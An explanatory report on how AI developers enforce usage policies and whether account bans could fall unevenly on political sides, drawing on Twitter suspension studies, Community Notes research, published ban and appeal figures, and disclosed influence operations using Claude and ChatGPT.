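# Enforcing AI usage policies when violations cluster on one political side

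## How AI developers enforce usage rules, and what a political gap in enforcement is

AI developers publish usage policies, which prohibit certain uses of their systems, and act against users who break them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists child exploitation, facilitating violence, harassment and fraud among its grounds for closing an account. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also covers election integrity and cybersecurity in its policy. Enforcement means everything a developer does to apply such rules, from a model's refusal of a single request to a permanent ban.

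A political gap in enforcement, or outcome gap, is a difference in how often a developer sanctions each political side. The sides may be two parties, left and right, or a government and its opposition. If a developer bans 3 in every 1,000 accounts on one side and 1 in every 1,000 on the other, the outcome gap is a ratio of three. Studies of account suspensions found that social networks have produced such gaps while applying one rule to everybody, because the two sides broke the rule at different rates. But a slanted rule, or software that misclassifies one side's vocabulary, can produce the same ratio.

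### The layers of enforcement

Enforcement begins in training. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Claude learns to apply a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and human trainers review its answers and reinforce the safer ones. The trained model then declines some requests by itself. A refusal denies the user one answer and is not included in a count of banned accounts, so a developer could have a political gap in refusals and none in bans, or the reverse.

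Classifiers are automated models that work alongside the main model and score a request, an output or a whole account for signs of a violation. Anthropic runs several at once, each a version of Claude built to detect one type of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that they have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless work. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam, for example, the system can steer the reply by adding instructions to the hidden text that guides Claude. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar toolkit of classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

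People review content after automated systems flag it, though how often is unclear. In its European report for 2024, OpenAI said that trained agents typically used manual review to identify violations that could lose someone an account, and that internal experts checked the agents' work. On its 2026 page, the company says only that its team "may review flagged content".

Some misuse only becomes visible across many conversations. Four hundred requests for political comments in different voices may be an influence operation, a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, even though any one of those requests would be unremarkable. Anthropic looks for such patterns using hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of account-level misuse. Specialist investigators handle the most serious cases.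 According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they pick up a lead from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners or public sources, then work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and policies, and share them with governments or the public when relevant. Some investigations concern political activity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the company's banning of two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

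OpenAI may first send a warning, which restricts nothing by itself, then suspend access temporarily, then close the account permanently. Serious violations can lead straight to closure, but OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. Anthropic also warns users before banning them in many cases. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to the user's prompts, so in principle a person can receive one for a request that Claude refused. Both companies let users contest a decision. Users banned by Anthropic log in and fill out a form, while those banned by OpenAI follow a link in the notice they received.

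### How many accounts developers ban

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every half-year. The last two columns below follow by division from its rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
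| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The newest row, published by Anthropic (2026) in July, differs sharply from the rest. Bans rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year. Appeals rose at about the same rate, but reversals rose about twenty-five-fold, making an appeal roughly three times as likely to succeed. Either a larger and cruder sweep of accounts or more lenient reviewers would produce that pattern, and the totals are not enough to distinguish the two. Enforcement has probably tightened again since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) cites the company's share-offering filing, in which Anthropic estimated that rule-breaking customers had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and said that it had expanded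 detection and restrictions in August and September.

These figures count accounts, so they don't measure how many people were banned or what opinions they held. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that a single reseller serving rival laboratories, which harvest Claude's answers to train their own models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one as Anthropic banned it. The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the usage policy for late 2024, and Anthropic (2025) repeated that wording for the following half-year. From the January 2026 edition onward, Anthropic (2026) also named breaches of its terms of service and of its rule on supported countries. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country can therefore be counted in the same total as someone who runs a network of fake voters.

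Anthropic does not break its ban totals down by rule. The closest figure it publishes is a separate count of child-safety reports, 15,079 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has figures only for government data requests and child-safety reports (126,597 in the same six months). OpenAI publishes a breakdown for the European Union because the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires one. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sorts its actions by type of violation, method of detection and kind of restriction. The number of actions can differ from the number of bans, because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and one piece of content can lead to several actions. Neither company's figures separate users by political side.

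Platforms in the EU reverse contested decisions far more often than Anthropic does. Agence Europe, citing the European Commission, reported that they reversed 30% of 165 million contested decisions over two years. The comparison is loose because many of those decisions removed a single post, and reinstating a post matters less than readmitting an account.

### How this differs from moderating a social network

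A violation on a social network is usually a post that other people can see, so a researcher who doubts the moderators' decision can often read the post and judge it independently. Most work with an AI model is private drafting. The developer sees the request and the draft but rarely learns whether the user published the text, where, or under what name. A novelist writing an extremist's monologue, a researcher producing sample propaganda, and someone starting a real campaign can all begin with nearly the same prompt. Outsiders see even less than the developer, so they cannot check a ban by reading the evidence themselves.

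There are exceptions, because some features of AI services resemble those of a platform. In 2024 OpenAI could disable a shared link to a conversation, or remove a customised version of ChatGPT from its public store, without acting against the owner's account. European law treats the services accordingly, and Anthropic counts only some parts of Claude.ai as covered by the Digital Services Act.

Political lean is also harder to observe. Researchers who study social networks can estimate which side someone supports from the accounts they follow and the links they share. A Claude or ChatGPT account has no follower list. The developer has the text, which shows content lean (the side a piece of writing favours), but this is an unreliable guide to user lean (the side its author supports). A campaign worker who asks for the opponent's best arguments, for example, will look like one of the opponent's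 supporters.

Many people use a model through another company's product, which connects to the model over an API, a channel for software. That company is the developer's direct customer. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that such customers assign an ID to each of their users and warn or suspend repeat offenders themselves, but passing the IDs on to Anthropic, in scrambled form, is optional. Without the IDs, the developer has little information to tell one end user from another. Anthropic therefore bases its API warnings on the level of violations across the customer's entire account, and banning the account cuts off all of the customer's users, whatever their conduct or politics.

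Recent arrangements for large firms give customers more of the enforcement work. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, introduced with the Claude Fable 5.1 model, the logs stay in the customer's own cloud while Anthropic's systems scan them for misuse. The customer's staff, rather than Anthropic's, do the human review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar data storage policy a month earlier. A developer that wanted to compare political sides would not have these users' conversations or the reviewers' decisions.

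### The quantities behind a gap

Four rates help explain an outcome gap. The violation rate is the share of a group's accounts or conversations that break a rule, whether or not the developer catches them. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the developer catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or conversations that the developer sanctions. Precision is the share of sanctions that fall on real violations.

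Write v for a group's violation rate, d for its detection rate and f for its false-positive rate. Then:

- share of the group sanctioned = (v × d) + ((1 − v) × f)
- precision = (v × d) ÷ share of the group sanctioned

The outcome gap is the first quantity for one side divided by the same quantity for the other. Take two sides, A and B, with 100,000 accounts each, and three invented cases:

| | Violation rate (A / B) | Detection rate (A / B) | False-positive rate (A / B) | Accounts sanctioned (A / B) | Outcome gap | Precision (A / B) |
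|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2% / 1% | 80% / 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1,698 / 899 | 1.9 | 94% / 89% |
| Case 2 | 1% / 1% | 80% / 80% | 0.9% / 0.1% | 1,691 / 899 | 1.9 | 47% / 89% |
| Case 3 | 1% / 1% | 80% / 38% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 899 / 479 | 1.9 | 89% / 79% |

The gap is the same in each case. In case 1, side A breaks the rule twice as often and enforcement is identical. In case 2, the sides behave alike, but the developer punishes nearly 900 innocent accounts on side A and about 100 on side B. In case 3, most of side B's violators go unpunished, which is unfair but easy to overlook because innocent users on both sides face the same small risk. Precision helps somewhat to tell the cases apart, but it can mislead. It differs between the sides even in case 1, because violations are rarer on side B and the same small number of false alarms makes up a larger share of the sanctions there.

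Anthropic's appeal figures show how easily these rates are confused. In the first half of 2026, the company reversed about 0.4% of its bans. If every reversal corrected a mistake, and most concerned bans from the same period, then at least that share of bans was wrong, and precision was at most about 99.6%. The real share of wrong bans could be much higher, since fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed. These figures can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, which requires the total number of innocent accounts. Better figures are feasible. Maynard notes in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* that the largest platforms' reports for late 2025 include precision and recall (another name for the detection rate) for automated detection, as the EU's standard template requires.

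### Where a gap can arise

A difference between political sides can enter at six points.

- Conduct: one side's users may break the rule more often. Foreign operators who pose as one side's supporters can also swell that side's count, if the developer goes by the content.
- The rule: a broadly worded ban may take in arguments or slogans that one side uses more, even where the conduct behind them is no worse.
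- Detection: a classifier may know one side's idiom or language better. OpenAI acknowledged that an earlier version of its moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. Investigators who follow outside tips will find more of whatever their informants watch for.
- Review: a person or a model has to decide whether an ambiguous draft is satire, research or the real thing, and may give one side the benefit of the doubt more readily.
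- Penalty: OpenAI weighs severity and past violations when it chooses a sanction. Heavy users have more chances to build up a record, so a side with more of them may lose more accounts at the same rate of violation per conversation.
- Appeal: one side may contest its bans more often, or win more often when it does. A gap measured before appeals will then differ from one measured after.

Small differences at successive stages multiply. Suppose side A's users are 1.2 times as likely as side B's to break a rule, and their violations are 1.2 times as likely to trigger a classifier, 1.2 times as likely to be confirmed by reviewers once flagged, and 1.2 times as likely to end in a ban once confirmed. Leaving false alarms aside, side A then loses accounts at about 2.1 times side B's rate, although an auditor would find a difference of only 20% at any single stage. Differences can also cancel. If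 side A breaks a rule twice as often but enforcement catches its violations half as often, the two sides have nearly equal ban rates despite a serious bias in detection.

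## What studies of social media found about uneven suspensions

The best evidence on what causes a political gap in suspensions comes from Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. For years, researchers could collect public posts, estimate each author's politics, and check months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. Outsiders can't do this with an AI developer's users, so the Twitter research has to serve as a stand-in. Most of these studies concern misinformation, and most find more of it among American conservatives.

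Earlier claims of bias rested on thin evidence. The writer Richard Hanania collected 22 examples of accounts Twitter had suspended and counted 21 Trump supporters among them. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, a scornful commentary on such claims, objects that several of the accounts belonged to neo-Nazis, including the American Nazi Party. More fundamentally, the sample contains only suspended accounts, so it can't show how many people on either side broke the rules or how many rule-breakers kept their accounts.

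### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute, David Rand of MIT and three colleagues published a study of Twitter users in *Nature* in October 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 at least once and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what these people shared in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts still existed.

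By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group (roughly 880 accounts) and 4.5% of the Biden group (roughly 200). The Trump group's suspension rate was about 4.4 times the Biden group's.

To find out whether the two groups had behaved alike, the researchers compared the news sites each group linked to. They chose 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated each site's trustworthiness. Since many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from a panel of ordinary people. The panel had 970 members, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* By the panel's ratings, the median user in the Trump group shared four times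 as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group. The fact-checkers' ratings also showed a large difference in the same direction.

The researchers then simulated a neutral policy, in which every link to a low-quality site carried a 1% chance of suspension regardless of who shared it. In the passage Techdirt quotes, this policy suspended 2.41 times as many people in the Trump group as in the Biden group. A user who shares *n* low-quality links is suspended with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The risk is about 10% for ten links and 33% for forty, so sharing four times as many links raises the risk somewhat less than fourfold. The 1% is illustrative, and a different value would give a different ratio. Still, 2.41 is well below the actual ratio of 4.4. Sharing low-quality links could explain a large part of the gap, but other violations, automated accounts or biased enforcement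 may have contributed the rest.

Seven other datasets showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news. They came from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments between 2016 and 2023, and included people in 16 countries. In one experiment across those countries, conservatives shared more plainly false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. In other data, conservative politicians in Britain and Germany linked to lower-quality news than liberal ones did. These datasets make it unlikely that the association in the 2020 sample was a fluke, but they cover only what people shared and include no further data on suspensions.

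Rand argued that if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts, that pattern would not have been enough to show bias against them either.

### Posts that both sides called misleading

The choice of judges is an obvious weakness in any study of misinformation. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tried to get around it by using judgements made by X's users. They studied Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. Notes don't suspend accounts, so the study provides evidence about what users posted rather than how X punished them.

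X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree both rate it as helpful, an approach known as bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at Twitter, built the algorithm on matrix factorisation, a method that explains a large table of ratings using a few numbers for each rater and each note. In its basic form, the model predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n* as:

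predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems to people in general. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints, and their product raises the predicted rating when both fall on the same side and lowers it when they fall on opposite sides. The algorithm then ignores the part of a note's popularity that comes from shared viewpoint and selects notes with a high enough iₙ. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the algorithm derives the spectrum from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and in practice negative values roughly match the political left.

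Suppose that left-wing raters sit at −1 and right-wing raters at +1, and set the baseline and the raters' generosity to zero. Note A gets an average of 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right, while note B gets 0.6 from each. If left-wing raters outnumber right-wing ones two to one, note A has the higher plain average, 0.63 against 0.60. The model fits note A with an iₙ of 0.5 and an fₙ of −0.4, and note B with an iₙ of 0.6 and an fₙ of zero. Note B ranks higher because its iₙ is higher, and adding left-wing raters does not change the order as long as the midpoint of the spectrum does not move. A very one-sided pool could move the midpoint, because the algorithm estimates it from the raters too.

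Renault and colleagues took 218,382 notes that contributors proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024, and sorted them by the party of each post's author.

| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that reached helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Number that reached helpful status | 13,658 | 5,911 |
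| Share of all helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

By this measure, contributors flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans had written 81.9% of the flagged posts, and smallest on the economy, where they had written 63.7%. Many proposed notes were evidently partisan attacks. Of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts, only 13 reached helpful status.

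The helpfulness rates matter more to the argument than the raw count. If left-leaning contributors had been attaching weak notes to Republicans' posts, those notes should have failed more often once right-leaning raters also judged them. Instead, Renault and colleagues found that the odds of being rated helpful were 63% higher for a note on a Republican's post, even after adjusting for the poster's verified status, follower count, volume of posts and topic. An outcome test similarly compares how often sanctions on each side turn out to be justified.

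The researchers had to estimate each user's party. One method, which scored users by the politicians and other public figures they followed, gave a gap of 1.7. Another, which also used social connections, placed users on an ideological scale from −2.5 to 2.5 and gave a gap of 2.1. When the two disagreed or one was missing, a language model read the user's 500 most recent posts. The headline figure of 2.3 includes only users on whom at least two of the three methods agreed. That probably leaves out some people with mixed or weak loyalties, which may be why it is higher than the other two figures. All three figures show a gap in the same direction, but the range from 1.7 to 2.3 shows that its size depends partly on how researchers assign people to sides.

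Posting volume does not explain why Republicans collected more notes. The researchers drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts from 2014 to 2024 containing the word "the" and estimated the politics of the people who wrote them. The Republican share had grown considerably since Musk's takeover, but Democrats still posted more, so the gap would be larger than 2.3 if measured per post.

This check rules out posting volume alone as the explanation, but a random post may have nothing to do with politics. Contributors write notes on factual claims that many people have seen. If Republicans made more political claims, or reached larger audiences, they could attract more notes without being more likely to mislead in any given claim. The researchers adjusted for followers and topic when they analyzed whether a proposed note succeeded, but not when they counted how many notes contributors proposed.

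The rates of 10.41% and 6.78% count notes that never received enough ratings for a decision as failures. Most notes fall into this group, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which examined later data. In that data, 8.9% of all human-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 68.5% of those that completed the rating process. Notes on Republicans' posts may therefore have done better partly because more people rated them, and the published rates can't separate that effect from the notes' quality.

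*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that contributors tend to write notes on their political opponents' posts and to mark down notes their opponents have written. Contributors also annotate Republicans' posts more often overall, whereas ordinary users who request notes disproportionately target Democrats' posts. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in 98,685 posts on which users had requested a note, with contributors more likely to respond if a Republican had written the post. That could be because the Republicans' posts were more misleading or because contributors preferred those targets. Bridging is meant to keep such preferences from affecting the final decision, but it cannot evaluate a post if nobody writes a note on it.

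Rand, one of the study's authors, was also on the programme's advisory board, according to the acknowledgements in *Birdwatch* (2022), the Twitter paper that introduced the algorithm. This is a reason to want outside checks, which are unusually easy here because X publishes the algorithm and its data.

### The dispute over the word "misinformation"

Critics of these studies argue that "misinformation" is too vague and contested to measure neutrally. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), a collection of scholars' statements, includes the objection that if fact-checkers lean liberal, or if the list of fake news sites leans conservative, the definition alone could produce the difference in sharing. A platform that used the same definition would then suspend more conservatives and regard the result as neutral.

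The lay ratings are the main reply to the charge of bias. Mosleh and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only the ratings from Republicans on their panel, which is hard to explain by liberal bias. Reason notes that the panel gave relatively high ratings to the conservative *New York Post* and *Daily Mail*, as well as to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. The lowest-rated sites included Before It's News and Real News Right Now, which few people on either side would defend.

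This answers the complaint about who did the rating, but the researchers still chose the 60 sites, and a list with more fringe sites from one side will produce more low-quality links on that side whoever rates it. Rating whole sites also gives only a rough measure of the quality of what users shared. An unreliable site can publish a true story, a reliable one can publish a false story, and a user may link to either to criticise it. Finally, Twitter enforced its own rules in 2020 and 2021, and Republicans who had a low opinion of a website might still have disagreed with Twitter about which posts deserved a suspension.

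Community Notes deals with some of this, because contributors choose the posts themselves, without researchers' help, and judge each one individually. But it treats agreement between left and right as a sign of accuracy. A false claim that nearly everyone on one side believes will rarely get a note, because that side's raters will reject the correction. If one party has more such claims, the algorithm will undercount that party's errors, and no one could detect this from the published ratings.

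Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often* criticizes the study on different grounds, but makes some mistakes. Renault and colleagues did not count how often Democrats requested notes, and the article wrongly suggests that the algorithm is hidden from them. Its better argument is that scepticism about vaccines was once common among affluent Democrats, so a study of health claims made fifteen years earlier might have pointed to the other party. Mosleh and colleagues also acknowledged in their own paper that the pattern might differ at other times.

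### Whether misconduct explains the suspensions

Even if one side shared more misinformation, that may not be why Twitter suspended that side's accounts. Mosleh and colleagues could see which accounts had disappeared, but they did not know Twitter's reasons.

The nine-month study period included the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. David Broniatowski of George Washington University, one of the scholars in Jackson's collection, notes that Twitter then removed 70,000 accounts affiliated with QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers disproportionately shared right-wing content. Some of those accounts may have been in the Trump group. If so, the 4.4 gap partly reflects an exceptional mass removal, which may have been justified but differs from routine enforcement against unreliable links.

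Automation is another possible reason for the gap in suspensions. The Trump group's accounts had a higher estimated likelihood of being bots, and platforms suspend bots for reasons unrelated to what they say about politics. The estimate is uncertain for any single account, but across thousands of accounts this difference could produce a gap even if the platform had no policy on misinformation.

A study of hate speech shows that it is risky to assume suspensions follow violations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled from all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets and accounts were still there.

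Across eight languages, Twitter had suspended 8.40% of the users who posted a hateful tweet and 8.18% of everyone else. About 20% of the hateful tweets were no longer on the site, though users will have deleted some of those themselves. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. After adjustment for features of the tweet and its author, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

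Tonneau and colleagues did not measure anyone's politics, and their data come from a single day. A user who had posted hate speech only the day before would count as non-hateful, which would make the suspension rates of the two groups look more alike. Hateful users in the American sample were suspended more often than others (9.6% against 3.8%), but the first figure rests on five suspensions among 52 users. Twitter may also have enforced its rules on hate speech and misinformation differently. Even so, the result weakens the argument that differences in conduct explain uneven suspensions, because if a platform barely enforces a rule, how often each side breaks it explains very little about who gets suspended. Violations of the rules on spam and scams, which Twitter seems to have enforced more actively, might explain more.

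A rule that doesn't mention politics can still affect one political side more. Broniatowski and co-authors found that during the pandemic, Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts. Its policy concerned false health claims, but vaccine scepticism had become more closely aligned with the right, so the removals probably affected conservatives more. Facebook also appears to have removed some pro-vaccine content. Broniatowski attributes the pattern to flawed enforcement rather than political bias, though the researchers relied on Facebook's stated policies and did not assess whether the company had departed from them for political reasons.

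None of the samples represents the public. People who post campaign hashtags are more politically active than most voters, and contributors choose which posts to annotate. According to MIT Sloan, Rand cautions that the 2020 findings may not apply to conservatives as a whole. Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, pointed out that the data were already old when the paper came out. X has changed its owner, staff and rules since the data were collected.

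The studies show that a gap in suspensions is not, by itself, evidence of bias. The two groups behaved differently, by a standard that Republican raters shared, and a neutral policy would have suspended more of one group than the other. But a platform could face more violations from one side and still punish that side too harshly or too leniently, and Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not rule out bias.

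### Why the sides differ, and whether the difference will last

Conservatives on Twitter seem to have seen more misinformation, so they could have shared more of it without being less honest than liberals. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, analysed more than 260 million tweets about COVID-19 from the first seven months of 2020. They scored users by the politics and factual reliability of the sites they linked to, then did the same for the accounts those users retweeted. What people shared resembled what they saw, with a correlation of 0.61 for politics and 0.50 for reliability.

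Users who shared more conservative sites also shared less reliable ones, but the correlation was only about −0.2, so political position accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in reliability. Hardliners on both the left and the right tended to share less reliable material than they had been exposed to, while moderates tended to filter it out. Among those who amplified misinformation, Rao and colleagues found that liberals were more active. A developer that compared only the average liberal with the average conservative would miss these patterns.

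Some of the misinformation that users share comes from politicians and other public figures. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand scored users by how often the public figures they followed had made claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact judged false. Users with worse scores were more likely to be conservative and shared lower-quality news. The link between worse scores and lower-quality news held after the researchers adjusted for ideology. Conservative users' greater tendency to share low-quality news may therefore stem partly from the politicians who led them at the time, and it could change under new leaders.

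Events also affect which side shares more false claims. The magazine Reason observes that Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, and that Democrats were surely the ones sharing dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. This is the magazine's impression, not a measurement. Mosleh and colleagues' datasets go back to 2016 and show conservatives sharing more low-quality news even then, so any reversal would break a pattern that lasted at least seven years.

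Amini, Bayiz and colleagues (2025), in *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, offer a theory of how the balance could shift. Their model contains 500 simulated people and ten news sources. Two players, one for each political side, control five sources each and try to pull public opinion towards themselves. In every round, each source publishes either a true story or a false one. False stories win extra attention immediately but damage the source's credibility, *c*, which changes according to the rule:

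next *c* = λ*c* + (1 − λ)*a*

The value of *a* is 1 for a true story and 0 for a false one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how long the public remembers. If λ is 0.9, one false story lowers a fully credible source's credibility from 1 to 0.9, and a true story in the next round raises it only to 0.91.

In the model, when the players begin with equal support, both use misinformation, mostly through their most partisan outlets. When one begins with less support, it uses more misinformation than its rival. The model doesn't specify whether the left or the right is weaker, so a party that lost popularity could become the weaker side. The model also produces an arms race, in which one player's best response to more misinformation from the other is to publish more of its own. Both sides' violation rates would then rise, and the gap between them might narrow.

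The model is only loosely related to suspension data, because it describes news sources rather than ordinary users. In the model, a side that plays the game more skilfully also spreads more misinformation, which is a competing explanation for the same asymmetry. Amini and colleagues call for empirical studies before anyone draws firm conclusions. If they are right about the weaker side, a ratio measured in one election cycle would be a poor guide to the next, and a platform that expects violations from one party could be slow to notice them from the other.

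## What is known about the politics of AI misuse

It is unknown whether the pattern seen on Twitter also exists among users of AI models, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its sanctions by political side. The available evidence is indirect and does not include a violation rate for each party. The companies have estimated how often users break election rules and have described some of the influence operations they shut down, while journalists and incident databases have tracked AI-made campaign material.

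### How often people break election rules

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About one conversation in 50,000 (0.002%) included a request that broke Anthropic's election rules. If all of these were among the election conversations, roughly one election conversation in 255 broke a rule.

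At that rate, a sample of 250,000 contains about five violations. Suppose Anthropic knew the politics of all five users and found that four supported the same party. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time if the two parties' supporters broke the rules equally often.

The 0.002% figure could be too high or too low. Anthropic produces such estimates by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one. One false alarm per 50,000 innocent conversations would produce the entire figure. Claude could also miss violations, because an influence operation may consist of conversations that look harmless one at a time. The figure covers only Claude.ai, so it leaves out people who connect their own software to the model.

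Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (3 December 2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the October sample. The company concluded that misuse had remained rare. Even rare misuse can come mostly from one political side, and this conclusion does not settle whether it did.

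Estimates of the political share of queries to other chatbots vary widely. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in two datasets, one from xAI's chatbot Grok and the other from WildChat, a collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Most people wanted facts and seldom asked whom to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's usage data, came to a similar conclusion. In a Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite, only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Election rules therefore don't forbid most political use, and any gap in sanctions between political sides would come from a very small and unusual group of users.

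### Who ran the influence operations

AI developers have published much more detail about influence operations than about ordinary users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who ran it | Main audience | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking coordinator tied to the Wagner mercenary group's influence branch | Central African Republic | For the government and Russia, against France and the opposition |
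| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | United States, Brazil, France, DR Congo | Whichever side was paying |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Malaysia | For the prime minister, against an opposition politician |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa | For Russian positions, against Moldova's president |
| People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iran and abroad | For the Iranian state, against its opponents and the Bahá'í minority |
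| One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | For the Awami League, out of power since 2024 |
| People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | For the group's leader, against the government and monarchists |
| One person in Kenya | Kenya | For the administration, against the opposition coalition |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN bodies and social media users | Against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics of the Emirates |

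The operators worked for incumbents in some countries and for their opponents in others, and few of the causes fit on a left-right scale. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable or new, so their proportions do not indicate what is typical.

The French agency is the hardest to assign to a political side. It ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It used Claude to rewrite the same story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. A developer that sorted these articles by political slant would record misconduct by both left and right, even though a single firm produced them all for money.

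Counting banned accounts would also distort comparisons between political causes. One person ran each operation, but the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts while the Kenyan operator used one. A tally of bans by cause would therefore show 29 for the Awami League and one for Kenya's administration.

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 mostly concern China, Russia and Iran. In February, the company described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

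The two probably Chinese clusters that OpenAI described in June focused on American policy. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs, and its operators asked for output that left out China's leader, Xi Jinping, and included only President Trump. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that some accounts invented personas of US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

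A Russian operation that OpenAI reported in August promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. One operator wrote German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another made a logo for a channel called "American Observer", which posed as an American outlet.

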